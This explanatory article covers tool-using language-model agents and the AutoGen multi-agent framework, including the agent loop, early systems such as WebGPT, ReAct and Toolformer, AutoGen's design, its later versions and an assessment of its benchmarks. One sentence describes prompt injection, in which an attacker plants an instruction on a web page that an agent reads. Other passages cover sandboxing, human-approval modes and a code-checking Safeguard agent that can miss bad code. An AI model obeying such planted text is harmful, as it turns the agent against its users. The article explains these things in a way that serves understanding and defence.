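# Tool use by language-model agents: how much it improves problem-solving, and what multi-agent frameworks such as AutoGen add

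## What is a tool-using agent?

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to other programs, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a company's database. The model writes a request to one of these programs, other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Coding assistants work this way, and so do customer-service systems that can issue refunds. Developers also use frameworks such as Microsoft's AutoGen to run several agents together, so that one agent can write a program and another can check it. Tools and extra agents may each improve the answers, but experiments have often not measured their effects separately.

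A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Everything the model can take into account at one moment has to fit into its context window, including the instructions, the question, any documents and whatever the model has written so far. OpenAI's product announcement *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) equated a window of 16,000 tokens with about 20 pages of text, and windows have grown a great deal since.

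A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies the prompts, runs the loop, executes the requests and manages what stays in the context window.

### One tool call, step by step

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates this with a question about the weather in Paris, which is answered in five steps.

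1. The scaffold puts a definition of the tool into the context, along with the user's question. The definition has a name (`get_weather`), a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the arguments a call must carry. Here the only argument is a location.
2. The model generates a structured request in place of an answer: `get_weather`, with the location set to Paris.
3. The scaffold reads the request, runs the weather program and receives a short record, `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`.
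4. The scaffold appends the request and the record to the context and runs the model again on the whole text.
5. The model, with the figure now in front of it, writes that it is 25°C in Paris. If the task needed more, it could emit another request, and steps 2 to 4 would repeat.

The model itself executes nothing, as Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, explains. The tool's code runs either on the developer's machines or, for common tools such as web search, on the model provider's servers. In both cases, software can refuse the model's request or ask a person about it before the code runs. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to require the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email or buys something.

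Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in symbols:

αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, and h₀ contains only the task. The function π, in practice the language model, maps the history to an action αₜ, which is a tool call consisting of a tool and values for its arguments. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ means that the scaffold appends the action and the observation to the history. In the Paris example, α₀ is the call to `get_weather`, o₀ is the record with the temperature, and h₁ is the question followed by both. If the history outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to remove part of it.

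The model itself stays the same throughout these equations. A tool affects what the agent does next only through the text it adds to the history, and a wrong search result enters that history in the same way as a right one. So does a sentence that an attacker has planted on a web page to pass as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Each step of the loop also runs the model again on a longer text. An agent with tools therefore tends to use more computation than a model that answers at once, and some of its advantage may come from that extra computation. For this reason, careful experiments set a token budget, which limits how many tokens each system may use.

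### What a tool can supply

Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they contribute. Some tools, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, perform computation. Others provide information that the model lacks, such as the current time or the contents of a database. A third group changes something in the world, for instance by posting to a website. Many tools do more than one of these things. A search engine computes which documents match a query and also retrieves text that is new to the model. SQL, a database language, can calculate a square root, look up a customer's name or insert a new record.

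The sorting matters because "improvement" means different things for different kinds of tool. A model without a calculator can still attempt a sum, so an experimenter can test it on the same questions with and without the calculator and subtract one score from the other. The same subtraction works for tools that supply missing information, but it shows less about problem-solving. A model without a weather service can only guess today's temperature, so a large gain shows mainly that it lacked the fact. The subtraction is useless for tools that take actions. A model can draft an email but cannot send one without a tool, so its score without the tool is always zero on a task that requires sending. Experimenters can instead measure how often an agent with the tool completes the task, how that compares with a person or another agent, and how often the agent does something nobody wanted.

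Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To find out what one component of a system contributes, researchers run an ablation: they remove that component, repeat the test and look at the difference. Kim and colleagues separate static benchmarks, which a model can answer in a single pass, from agentic ones, which require it to act, observe and adapt. Their criterion compares the best expected score with interaction, R(interactive), to the best score from a single pass, R(single), and calls a task agentic when

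[R(interactive) − R(single)] / R(interactive) > δ

for some threshold δ that depends on the task. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is static by this test. SWE-bench Verified, where the system has to repair reported faults in real software projects, is agentic. The line moves as models improve, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, since a task that needs interaction this year may yield to a single pass later.

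### From WebGPT to models trained on tools

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways developers have got models to use tools into prompting, supervised training on examples, and training by reward. Developers of the early systems tried all three within about fifteen months.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text-only web browser. The model could issue commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage for later use. GPT-3 could not write these commands in the right format without further training, so people demonstrated the browser on about 6,000 questions, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Judges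 preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The demonstrators had the same browser, so that 56% doesn't measure the value of browsing. The best version also wrote 64 answers to every question and kept the one that the second model rated highest. In 68% of comparisons, it beat an otherwise identical version that wrote only one answer. Both versions had the same tool, so the difference came from the extra computation used to write more answers and choose among them.

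*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) needed no training. It prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with a handful of worked examples that each alternated written thoughts, actions and observations. The model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. In the notation above, a thought is an action that returns no observation and only lengthens the history that the next action depends on. The researchers also tried one version of the examples without the thoughts and another without the actions. They tested on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

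| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | Fever (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Thoughts only (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct: thoughts and actions | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, falling back on the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Compared with reasoning from memory, search improved scores on Fever but slightly lowered them on HotpotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without search, and for none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The 23% partly reflects the Wikipedia interface,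 which was deliberately crude. The best scores came from combining search with voting, which again means more computation as well as more information.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained tool use into a model's weights. The researchers had GPT-J, a small model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert candidate tool calls into ordinary web text. Their software ran every call and kept it only if seeing the call and its result lowered the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold, compared both with seeing no call and with seeing the call without its result. For example, in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator call just before "29%" helps the model predict that number. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the text with the remaining calls in it.

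The Toolformer paper includes an ablation on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. The original GPT-J scored 7.5, while Toolformer scored 40.4 with tool calls and 14.8 without them. Of the gain of about 33 points, roughly 7 came from the additional training and 26 from the calculator. GPT-3, some 25 times larger, scored 14.0 without tools. Toolformer was still barely an agent, since it could make only one call per question and could not feed the output of one tool into another.

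Companies soon built tool use into their commercial interfaces. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 further trained to detect when a call was needed and to write its arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Developers no longer had to extract the model's decision from free-form prose.

Current models get much more training of this kind. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach its o3 and o4-mini models of April 2025 when to use a tool as well as how. Both models search the web or run Python in the middle of their reasoning. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tools, including a command line and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than a developer's own tool for the same job. Such training complicates ablations, because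 a model that has practised with an interpreter may depend on it. Taking the interpreter away from that model doesn't measure the same thing as giving one to a model that never had it.

The remaining obstacle was that every data source needed its own connector to every application. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed a common standard. The owner of a data source or service puts it behind a server that follows the protocol, and any application that also follows the protocol can connect to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls through the protocol in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level. The foundation, an industry body, gives no absolute count for ChatGPT, so a low starting point may explain much of the increase. It also notes that one request can trigger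 several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may involve the calendar, recent messages, related emails and a few documents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a method of granting access that was designed for a person approving a connection in a browser. Increasingly, the callers are agents that run in the cloud while the user is away, or that pass part of their authority to other agents. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, lists a standard way to recognise such agents among the priorities for coming releases.

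### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one in which a single model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. It is still a single agent even if it has sixteen tools and criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has two or more model instances that exchange messages or share a memory while they work on a task. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by who communicates with whom.

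- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step puts their outputs together.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines what comes back.
- **Decentralized:** every agent exchanges messages with every other, usually over several rounds of debate.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the subagents can also message one another.

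The arrangements also differ in how many model calls they make. One agent that takes up to k steps makes on the order of k calls. A team of n independent agents that each take k steps makes about nk, and a lead agent that runs r rounds with n such subagents brings the total to around rnk. Three agents with ten steps each make thirty calls before their work is combined. If such a team beats a single agent, the reason may be the extra calls, so a fair test would give the single agent more steps or each team member fewer.

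The number of agents in a system depends on how "agent" is defined. Two of Toolformer's five tools were themselves neural networks, one for question answering and one for translation, but Toolformer would not usually be called a multi-agent system. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as anything that can send and receive messages, whether it uses a language model, a tool, a person or some mixture of these. A conversation between two AutoGen agents can therefore involve only one language model, which makes it a single-agent system by Kim and colleagues' definition.

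## How does AutoGen organise tool use among agents?

AutoGen treats tool use as a conversation between agents. To run a program, a language model writes it in a message to another agent, which runs it and replies with the output. Wu and colleagues call this approach conversation programming. A developer decides how each agent produces its replies, which agent replies to which, and when the exchange stops.

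### Conversable agents and automatic replies

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, a software object with a role, a record of the messages it has sent and received, and at least one way of producing a reply: a language model, a tool or a person. An agent with several ways of replying might ask a person first and run code if the person adds nothing. Two ready-made types cover most uses. `AssistantAgent` replies with a language model. `UserProxyAgent` stands in for the user and replies with whatever the user types, or with the output of code it has run.

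All agents share three functions. `send` passes a message to another agent, `receive` accepts one, and `generate_reply` produces an answer. By default, an agent that receives a message calls `generate_reply` and sends the result back to the sender. A developer who has set up two agents therefore only has to send the opening message, and the agents then keep replying to each other without a separate module directing them.

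Developers can replace the standard behaviour with their own reply function. Wu and colleagues built a chess game this way, in which a board agent checks every move. Its reply function uses a language model to turn a player's message into standard notation. If the move is illegal, the function returns an error and the player has to try again.

Automatic replies would continue indefinitely without a stopping rule, so each agent checks incoming messages against a termination condition. Developers can also cap the number of consecutive automatic replies. In a tutorial for AutoGen 0.2, one agent is given the number 53 and another has to guess it. The run ends after seven guesses, when a message containing "53" arrives. The condition only matches text, so a message ruling out 53 would also have ended the game.

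AutoGen controls tool use partly through instructions in plain English. Under the assistant's default instructions, the model should write complete programs, because the user cannot edit them, and print any results it needs. If a program fails, the model should correct it and send the whole program again. It should write TERMINATE when everything is done. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so the rest of the system has to cope with exceptions. In the AutoGen tutorial on running code, for example, the model wrote two blocks of code in one message, although its instructions allowed no more than one. The first block installed some packages and the second plotted the share prices of Tesla and Meta. The software ran both in order.

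### A mathematics problem from start to finish

Wu and colleagues print a complete run on a problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The task is to simplify √160/√252 × √245/√108 and to leave no root in the denominator. The user proxy sends the problem to the assistant, which runs on GPT-4. The assistant replies with a short explanation and a Python program. Stripped of its comments and condensed, the program is:

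```python
from sympy import sqrt
x = (sqrt(160)/sqrt(252)) * (sqrt(245)/sqrt(108))
print(x.simplify())
```

SymPy is a Python library for exact algebra. The user proxy finds the code in the message, runs it and replies with the printed result, `5*sqrt(42)/27`, and an exit code of 0, meaning the program finished without an error. The result is correct. The assistant then replies TERMINATE, and the conversation ends after two calls to the language model.

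The first program worked, so this run includes no correction. When Wu and colleagues gave the same problem to AutoGPT, a single-agent system, its program called `math.simplify`, a function that doesn't exist in Python's mathematics module, and Python stopped with an error. If AutoGen's assistant had made this mistake, the user proxy would have sent back the error message and a non-zero exit code, and the model would have rewritten the program with that message in its context. The cycle can repeat until the program works or the conversation reaches its cap.

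A program can exit with code 0 and still calculate the wrong thing. In the share-price example, the model's program worked out each company's gain since January by adding up the daily percentage changes. This is wrong because a share that halves one day and doubles the next is back where it started, but −50% and +100% add up to +50%. The program ran without an error and printed a message that it had saved the chart. The assistant received that message but not the chart, and it ended the conversation with TERMINATE.

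The standard pair is a single-agent system by Kim and colleagues' definition, because the user proxy's model is off by default. A developer can turn that model on, according to the documentation for AG2, a project that later split off from AutoGen. Otherwise, the user proxy only serves as the environment E in the agent loop. If the default pair outperforms the same model without an interpreter, the result is evidence that running code helps, but little evidence that teamwork does.

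### Human approval and where the code runs

The user proxy runs whatever code the assistant writes, so the developer has to decide whether a person sees it first. AutoGen puts the step for human input before the automatic reply and offers three modes for that step.

| Mode | When AutoGen asks a person | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `NEVER` | At no point | The termination conditions alone end the run |
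| `TERMINATE` | When a termination condition applies | A reply from the person continues the conversation and resets the count of automatic replies |
| `ALWAYS` | Before every reply | The person can answer, stop the run, or skip and let the automatic reply go ahead |

Conversable agents generally default to `TERMINATE`, but the user proxy defaults to `ALWAYS`. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with `ALWAYS`, even for a system that will eventually run unattended, and switching to `NEVER` once it has worked on a small scale. Even under `ALWAYS`, the user proxy runs the code if the person skips their turn.

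A code executor runs the code, and version 0.2 has two main kinds. The command-line executor saves each block of code to a file and runs it in a new process, so nothing in memory carries over from one message to the next. The Jupyter executor keeps a single session open for the whole conversation, so an agent analysing a large dataset, for example, doesn't have to reload it at every step.

AutoGen can run code directly on the host machine (the computer running AutoGen) or inside a Docker container, a type of sandbox. On the host, a generated program can generally access whatever the AutoGen process can. The share-price program ran on the host, so its install command acted on the developer's own Python installation. In a container, a program can use only the resources the developer has made available. These include a shared working folder, so a faulty program could still damage the files there.

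Until January 2024, AutoGen ran generated code on the host by default. Microsoft (2024) changed the default to Docker in version 0.2.8 because new users could easily overlook the risk. AutoGen now stops with an error if Docker isn't running, unless the user has explicitly chosen to run code on the host.

### Patterns with more agents

AutoGen can also make a second conversation available as a tool. In one of the paper's examples, a student works on a mathematics problem with an assistant whose model can call a function, `ask_for_expert`. If the model cannot find a satisfactory solution, it calls the function with a message, perhaps the problem itself or a request to check an answer. The function opens a separate conversation between a human expert and the expert's own assistant, while the student's conversation waits. It returns only the final message from the expert's side, so the student's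 assistant does not see the discussion that led to it.

A reply function can do something similar by keeping one conversation open while the agent consults other agents. Wu and colleagues used this to rebuild OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier stopped shipping to a particular coffee roastery. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer, which writes code to answer it. The Commander then sends the code to a Safeguard, which checks it for malicious instructions and information leaks. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the output. If the Safeguard objects or the program crashes, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer with the details.

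In this design, only the Commander can run code. The Writer has no interpreter, so it cannot bypass the Safeguard. But the Safeguard is a language model and can approve code it should have stopped.

AutoGen's document-search application also gives the tool to one agent, the user proxy, which holds a database of passages and sends the assistant those most similar to the question. If they don't contain the answer, the assistant writes "UPDATE CONTEXT" in its reply, and the user proxy fetches the next most similar passages. The phrase serves as a tool call, though it is ordinary text with no schema or arguments.

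The order of speakers in OptiGuide is largely fixed, whereas in a group chat it depends on the conversation. A manager agent, `GroupChatManager`, repeats three steps:

1. It selects the next speaker, using a language model whose prompt takes account of the agents' roles and the conversation so far.
2. It collects that agent's reply.
3. It broadcasts the reply to all the other agents.

In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues put four agents in such a group: a user proxy to take human input, an engineer to write code, a critic to review it and an executor to run it. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest. The developer doesn't have to plan who speaks when, which is convenient for open-ended work, but the manager may call on the executor before the critic has reviewed the code. A developer who needs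 a review before every execution would have to build that rule in, as OptiGuide does.

Group chat falls between two arrangements that Kim and colleagues describe. The manager controls the order of speaking, but it doesn't divide the task or combine the results as a lead agent would. The members all see the same conversation, as in a decentralized team. The drawback is that each message lengthens every agent's history, including the histories of agents that don't need it.

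### CAMEL, BabyAGI and MetaGPT

Other multi-agent systems appeared in 2023. CAMEL has chat agents work together by playing assigned roles. BabyAGI is a Python script in which one agent creates tasks, another prioritises them and a third carries them out. MetaGPT gives models different roles in a software project. Wu and colleagues compared these systems with AutoGen as follows.

| System | Conversation pattern | Runs generated code | Human involvement during a run |
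|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Flexible | Yes | Can join the chat or skip a turn |
| CAMEL | Static | No | No |
| BabyAGI | Static | No | No |
| MetaGPT | Static | Yes | No |

"Static" means that the arrangement of agents stays the same whatever the input. AutoGen's developers chose the table's criteria, and they warned that the other projects were changing quickly, so the table shows the projects only as they were in 2023. It also compares different kinds of software, since Wu and colleagues class AutoGen and CAMEL as general infrastructure for building applications, and BabyAGI and MetaGPT as specific systems. A fixed order of work limits a single-purpose program less.

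Code execution matters most for separating the effect of tools from that of teamwork. Wu and colleagues found that CAMEL failed on most of the problems they tried. They blamed its inability to run code and concluded that role-play between models is not enough. They may be right, but CAMEL and AutoGen also differ in their prompts and conversation patterns, and they did not test CAMEL with an interpreter added and nothing else changed. In the same preliminary trials, MetaGPT could run code but still did badly on mathematics. Given a problem, it began developing software to solve it and usually never reached an answer.

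### AutoGen since 2023

Wu and colleagues first developed AutoGen inside FLAML, an open-source machine-learning project, and moved it to its own repository in October 2023. They warned in their paper that large agent workflows could become hard to log and adjust. Users soon had related complaints, which Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* lists as architectural constraints, an inefficient programming interface, and too few ways to debug a run or intervene in it.

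Version 0.4 was a complete redesign. Its developers first released it in October 2024, according to *AutoGen 0.4*, a workshop page from the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, and Microsoft (2025) published a fuller launch announcement the following January. The new core is event-driven and asynchronous. An agent responds to messages as they arrive while other agents can continue working, and the agents can run on different computers. A simpler layer on top, AgentChat, keeps the assistant, the user proxy and the group chat in a form that users of version 0.2 would recognise.

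The redesign also lets the assistant run tools itself, without a user proxy. In the examples in AutoGen's README, the assistant has its own list of tools and may go through up to ten rounds of calls. One example connects an assistant to a web browser through the Model Context Protocol. Another gives a general assistant two other agents as tools, one for mathematics and one for chemistry, much as `ask_for_expert` did in 2023.

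By then, the original team had split. Saplin recounts in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* that some of AutoGen's creators left Microsoft's project in September 2024 and set up their own version, AG2, in November. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, led AG2. It kept the names `autogen` and `pyautogen` on PyPI, the public Python package index, so anyone who installed AutoGen under either name after the split got AG2's code instead of Microsoft's. In a 2025 study, "AutoGen" alone could therefore refer to either project.

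AG2 has since replaced the original design as well. According to AG2's *Release History*, the older framework continues as AG2 Classic and receives only critical and security fixes. In the new version, agents communicate over channels with set rules. A consulting channel, for example, allows one question and one reply and then closes. The nearest equivalent to a group chat is a workflow channel, where the developer defines the conditions for passing the conversation between agents.

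In October 2025, Microsoft introduced the Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building agents. Microsoft said that developers wanted both AutoGen's experimental ways of combining agents and Semantic Kernel's stability. Version 1.0, released on 3 April 2026, keeps group chat and adds stable support for several other patterns, including one based on Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents for web and file tasks (Microsoft, 2026). Workflows can pause for human approval and resume after an interruption. Developers can also insert their own code at each stage of an agent's run, for example to log its actions or enforce a company policy.

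According to the software company Atlan, AutoGen went into maintenance mode on 2 October 2025, two days after its last feature release, version 0.7.5. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft said at the time it would keep providing bug fixes, security patches and stability updates. By August 2026, the README described AutoGen as community managed, warned that responses to questions might be limited, and directed new users to the Agent Framework.

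## What did AutoGen's own experiments show?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on mathematics, document search, simulated household tasks, supply-chain questions, web browsing, chess and a dozen mixed tasks. AutoGen matched or beat the alternatives on most of these. But many of the experiments compare whole systems that differ in several ways, so we can't tell which part of AutoGen helped when it scores higher. The experiments that add or remove a single agent or feature are more informative.

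### Mathematics

The largest experiment used all 5,000 test problems in MATH. The standard pair, with GPT-4 as the assistant's model, solved 69.48% of them, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. The gap of 14.3 percentage points, or 715 problems, is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error is about one point.

Wu and colleagues compared more systems on a smaller set of 120 problems from level 5, the hardest in MATH. They took 20 from each of six subjects and left out geometry. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, the full test set has 1,324 problems at this level, drawn from competitions for strong American school students. AutoGen and plain GPT-4 competed with four other systems:

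- **ChatGPT with Code Interpreter**, OpenAI's built-in facility for running Python.
- **ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha**, a plugin that sends queries to a mathematics engine.
- **LangChain ReAct with Python**, a single agent from the LangChain framework that alternates written thoughts with code.
- **Multi-agent debate**, in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a third moderates, all without tools.

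AutoGen solved the most problems. The debaters and the LangChain agent both solved fewer than GPT-4 did alone. Small differences on this set could be due to chance, because a score near 50% on 120 problems has a margin of error of about nine points.

Wu and colleagues also ran each system three times on two level-5 problems, and the transcripts suggest some reasons why a model with Python could do worse than the same model without it.

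| System | Square-root problem | Number-theory problem |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT with Code Interpreter | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LangChain ReAct with Python | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The correct answer to the square-root problem is 5√42/27. In the LangChain run that Wu and colleagues print, the agent calculated in decimals and answered 1.2001…, which has the right value but isn't in the simplified form the question required. Wolfram Alpha returned two equal expressions, 5√42/27 and 5√(14/3)/9, and GPT-4 chose the one that still had a fraction under the root. AutoGPT kept writing programs that never printed their results. In all three cases the model had a capable tool but gave it the wrong instructions or mishandled the result. The debaters had no tool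 to check their arithmetic, and they gave three different wrong answers.

AutoGen's default instructions tell the agent to print results, which guards against AutoGPT's mistake. Wu and colleagues ran AutoGPT without modification and used LangChain's agent with its default prompt, so these comparisons test the quality of each system's instructions as well as its design. They left AutoGPT out of the larger tests because it could not use the results of its own code.

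The AutoGen paper also reports a test in which a person gave hints on a problem that none of the systems had solved alone. The problem was to find the plane that bisects the angle between two given planes and passes through a given point. The person told the system to set the distances to the two planes equal, then consider both signs of the absolute value, then use the point to choose between the two solutions. AutoGen reached the answer in all three attempts, each ChatGPT system in two, and AutoGPT in none. The hints contain most of the solution, so the test mainly measured whether a system could follow directions and do the algebra.

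### Separating tools from teams

The mathematics systems differ in whether they have tools and how many model instances they run. Sorting them by both properties shows which conclusions the experiments support.

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **One model instance** | GPT-4 alone | AutoGen's assistant and user proxy; ChatGPT with Code Interpreter; ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha; LangChain ReAct with Python |
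| **Several model instances** | Multi-agent debate | None |

AutoGen's winning pair is in the top row because only the assistant runs a model. Let S(tools, 1) be the score of one model instance with tools and S(none, 1) its score without them. The result on the full test set is then

S(tools, 1) − S(none, 1) = 69.48 − 55.18 = 14.30 points

This gain comes from letting GPT-4 run code, read the output and try again, and from AutoGen's instructions. Measuring what a team adds once tools are available requires S(tools, several) − S(tools, 1), but the bottom-right cell is empty. MetaGPT would belong there, but Wu and colleagues tried it only in preliminary trials.

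The 120-problem set does allow a comparison down the left-hand column, where debate lowered the score. This is evidence against only one debate procedure, which Wu and colleagues had to modify for the test, and others might do better. In the top row, the LangChain result shows that access to Python isn't enough by itself, since an interpreter with poor prompting left GPT-4 worse off.

A separate experiment with Code Interpreter supports attributing the 14-point gap to running code. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved 69.7% of MATH, almost exactly AutoGen's score, with no second agent. They raised accuracy to 84.3% by prompting the model to check each answer with more code and keep trying until the check succeeded, and by taking a vote among several answers that gave more weight to verified ones. The prompts differed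 from AutoGen's, and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed too, so the near-tie with AutoGen is partly luck. Still, the result suggests that AutoGen's conversational format contributed little to the gap.

The main control missing from AutoGen's own comparison is for computation. The assistant could call GPT-4 again after every result, but Wu and colleagues did not give plain GPT-4 an equal token budget. *MathChat* (2023), an earlier study of the same two-agent design by an overlapping group of researchers, allowed up to 15 messages per problem. A fairer baseline would let plain GPT-4 use a similar number of tokens for reasoning or for several attempts.

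Plain GPT-4 was also a weak baseline because its settings were not tuned. AG2's *Does Model and Inference Parameter Matter in LLM Applications?*, a post from the AutoGen project, describes tuning settings such as the temperature (how random the model's output is) and the number of responses per question. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on competition problems by 20% with the same prompt and weights. On hard problems, the score rose from about 20% to 35%, and the cost fell. Tuning might therefore have closed some of AutoGen's lead over plain GPT-4 without an interpreter.

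The 14-point gap applies to GPT-4 in 2023. Current models score near the maximum on MATH, so researchers need harder problems to measure what an interpreter adds today.

### Searching again when the first search fails

The document-search application is another case of one model with a tool. To test whether it helps to let the assistant request more passages, Wu and colleagues compared a version that could do so with one that had to answer from the first batch. They used 6,775 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, and a collection of 5,332 documents.

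They scored the answers by recall and by F1. Recall, R, is here the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer. Precision, P, is the share of the system's words that belong to the reference answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The version with repeated search did better, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the mechanism "plays a non-trivial role". In a check on the first 500 questions, the version without repeated search had a recall of 62.6% and an F1 of 23.4%. The F1 is probably low because the model tends to write full sentences where the reference answer is a name or a date.

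The assistant requested more passages on about 19.4% of the questions, or roughly 1,300. For example, on a question about who carried the American flag at an opening ceremony, the first batch didn't contain the answer and the next one did. Each request also required another call to the model, so the gain reflects more searching and more computation.

Even the version limited to one search beat an earlier published result for GPT-3.5 with DPR, a different search method. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their own search component, so this result isn't evidence that conversation between agents helps.

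A programming example shows the value of retrieval more directly. Wu and colleagues asked for code that uses FLAML, a machine-learning library, with Spark, a system for spreading work across computers. FLAML had gained its Spark functions in December 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 invented a parameter called `spark` when it worked without retrieval, but used the correct one, `use_spark`, when given the current documentation. Retrieval helped here by supplying a missing fact, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

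AutoGen had no such advantage on MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small browser tasks such as ticking boxes or closing a dialog. An assistant chose the actions and an executor carried them out in the browser. The pair succeeded 52.8% of the time across 49 tasks, 3.6% lower than RCI, a method designed for that benchmark, in which the model criticises its own output. AutoGen's benefit here was that its developers could reuse the standard assistant without changes.

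### A third agent for household tasks

Wu and colleagues tested an added agent more directly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. A typical task is to put a hot apple in the fridge, which can take more than 40 steps. In their basic system, an assistant chose each action, and an executor carried it out and reported the result. They then added a "grounding agent" that supplied facts about how the simulated world works, and ran both versions on 134 tasks.

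| System | Average success (%) | Best of three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 54 | 66 |
| AutoGen, two agents | 54 | 63 |
| AutoGen, three agents | 69 | 77 |

Adding the third agent raised the average success rate by 15 percentage points, or about 20 tasks. Extra attempts don't explain this gain, since the three-agent system's average was higher than the two-agent system's best-of-three score. ReAct's 54% is less comparable, because ReAct ran on an older OpenAI model than the GPT-3.5 version AutoGen used.

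The third agent's contribution was very specific, however. Wu and colleagues had read failed attempts and listed the basic knowledge that the assistant seemed to lack. For example, the assistant often confused finding an object with picking it up, and then repeated an impossible action. The grounding agent's message included the line "You must find and take the object before you can examine it." The agent sent this advice at the start of a task and again whenever the assistant chose the same action three times in a row.

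The gains were largest on tasks that involve looking at an object, which the advice fits best. Success on these tasks rose from 50% to 78%, but on cleaning tasks it rose only from 58% to 64%.

The experiment shows that a well-timed hint helps. A few lines of ordinary software could have counted the repeated actions and inserted the same hint into a single agent's context, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. The hints also came from studying failures. If those failures occurred on the 134 test tasks, the 15-point gain overstates how much the agent would help in a new setting.

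### OptiGuide and the Safeguard

The supply-chain experiment used OptiGuide, which predates AutoGen. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, designed it to work alongside an optimization solver, the software that calculates the best plan from a set of costs and constraints. They deployed it for planning where to place servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud business. To answer the question about a supplier that stops shipping to a roastery, the Writer agent adds one constraint to the solver's model:

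```python
model.addConstr(x['supplier1', 'roastery2'] == 0, 'prohibit')
```

The solver then finds the best plan that doesn't use that route, and the Writer explains the result, for example that total cost would rise by 10.5%.

Rebuilding OptiGuide in AutoGen cut its core code from over 430 lines to 100. Wu and colleagues also compared the new version with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter in a user study with one expert programmer, who asked each system ten questions. Each answered eight correctly. The programmer needed about a minute and a half per question with OptiGuide, and 4 minutes 35 seconds with Code Interpreter. Much of that difference arose because Code Interpreter could not run Gurobi, the commercial solver that the questions required, so the programmer had to download the code and run it by hand. Wu and colleagues estimate that, on 2,000 questions across five applications, OptiGuide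 reduced the number of prompts a user had to type by a factor of three to five.

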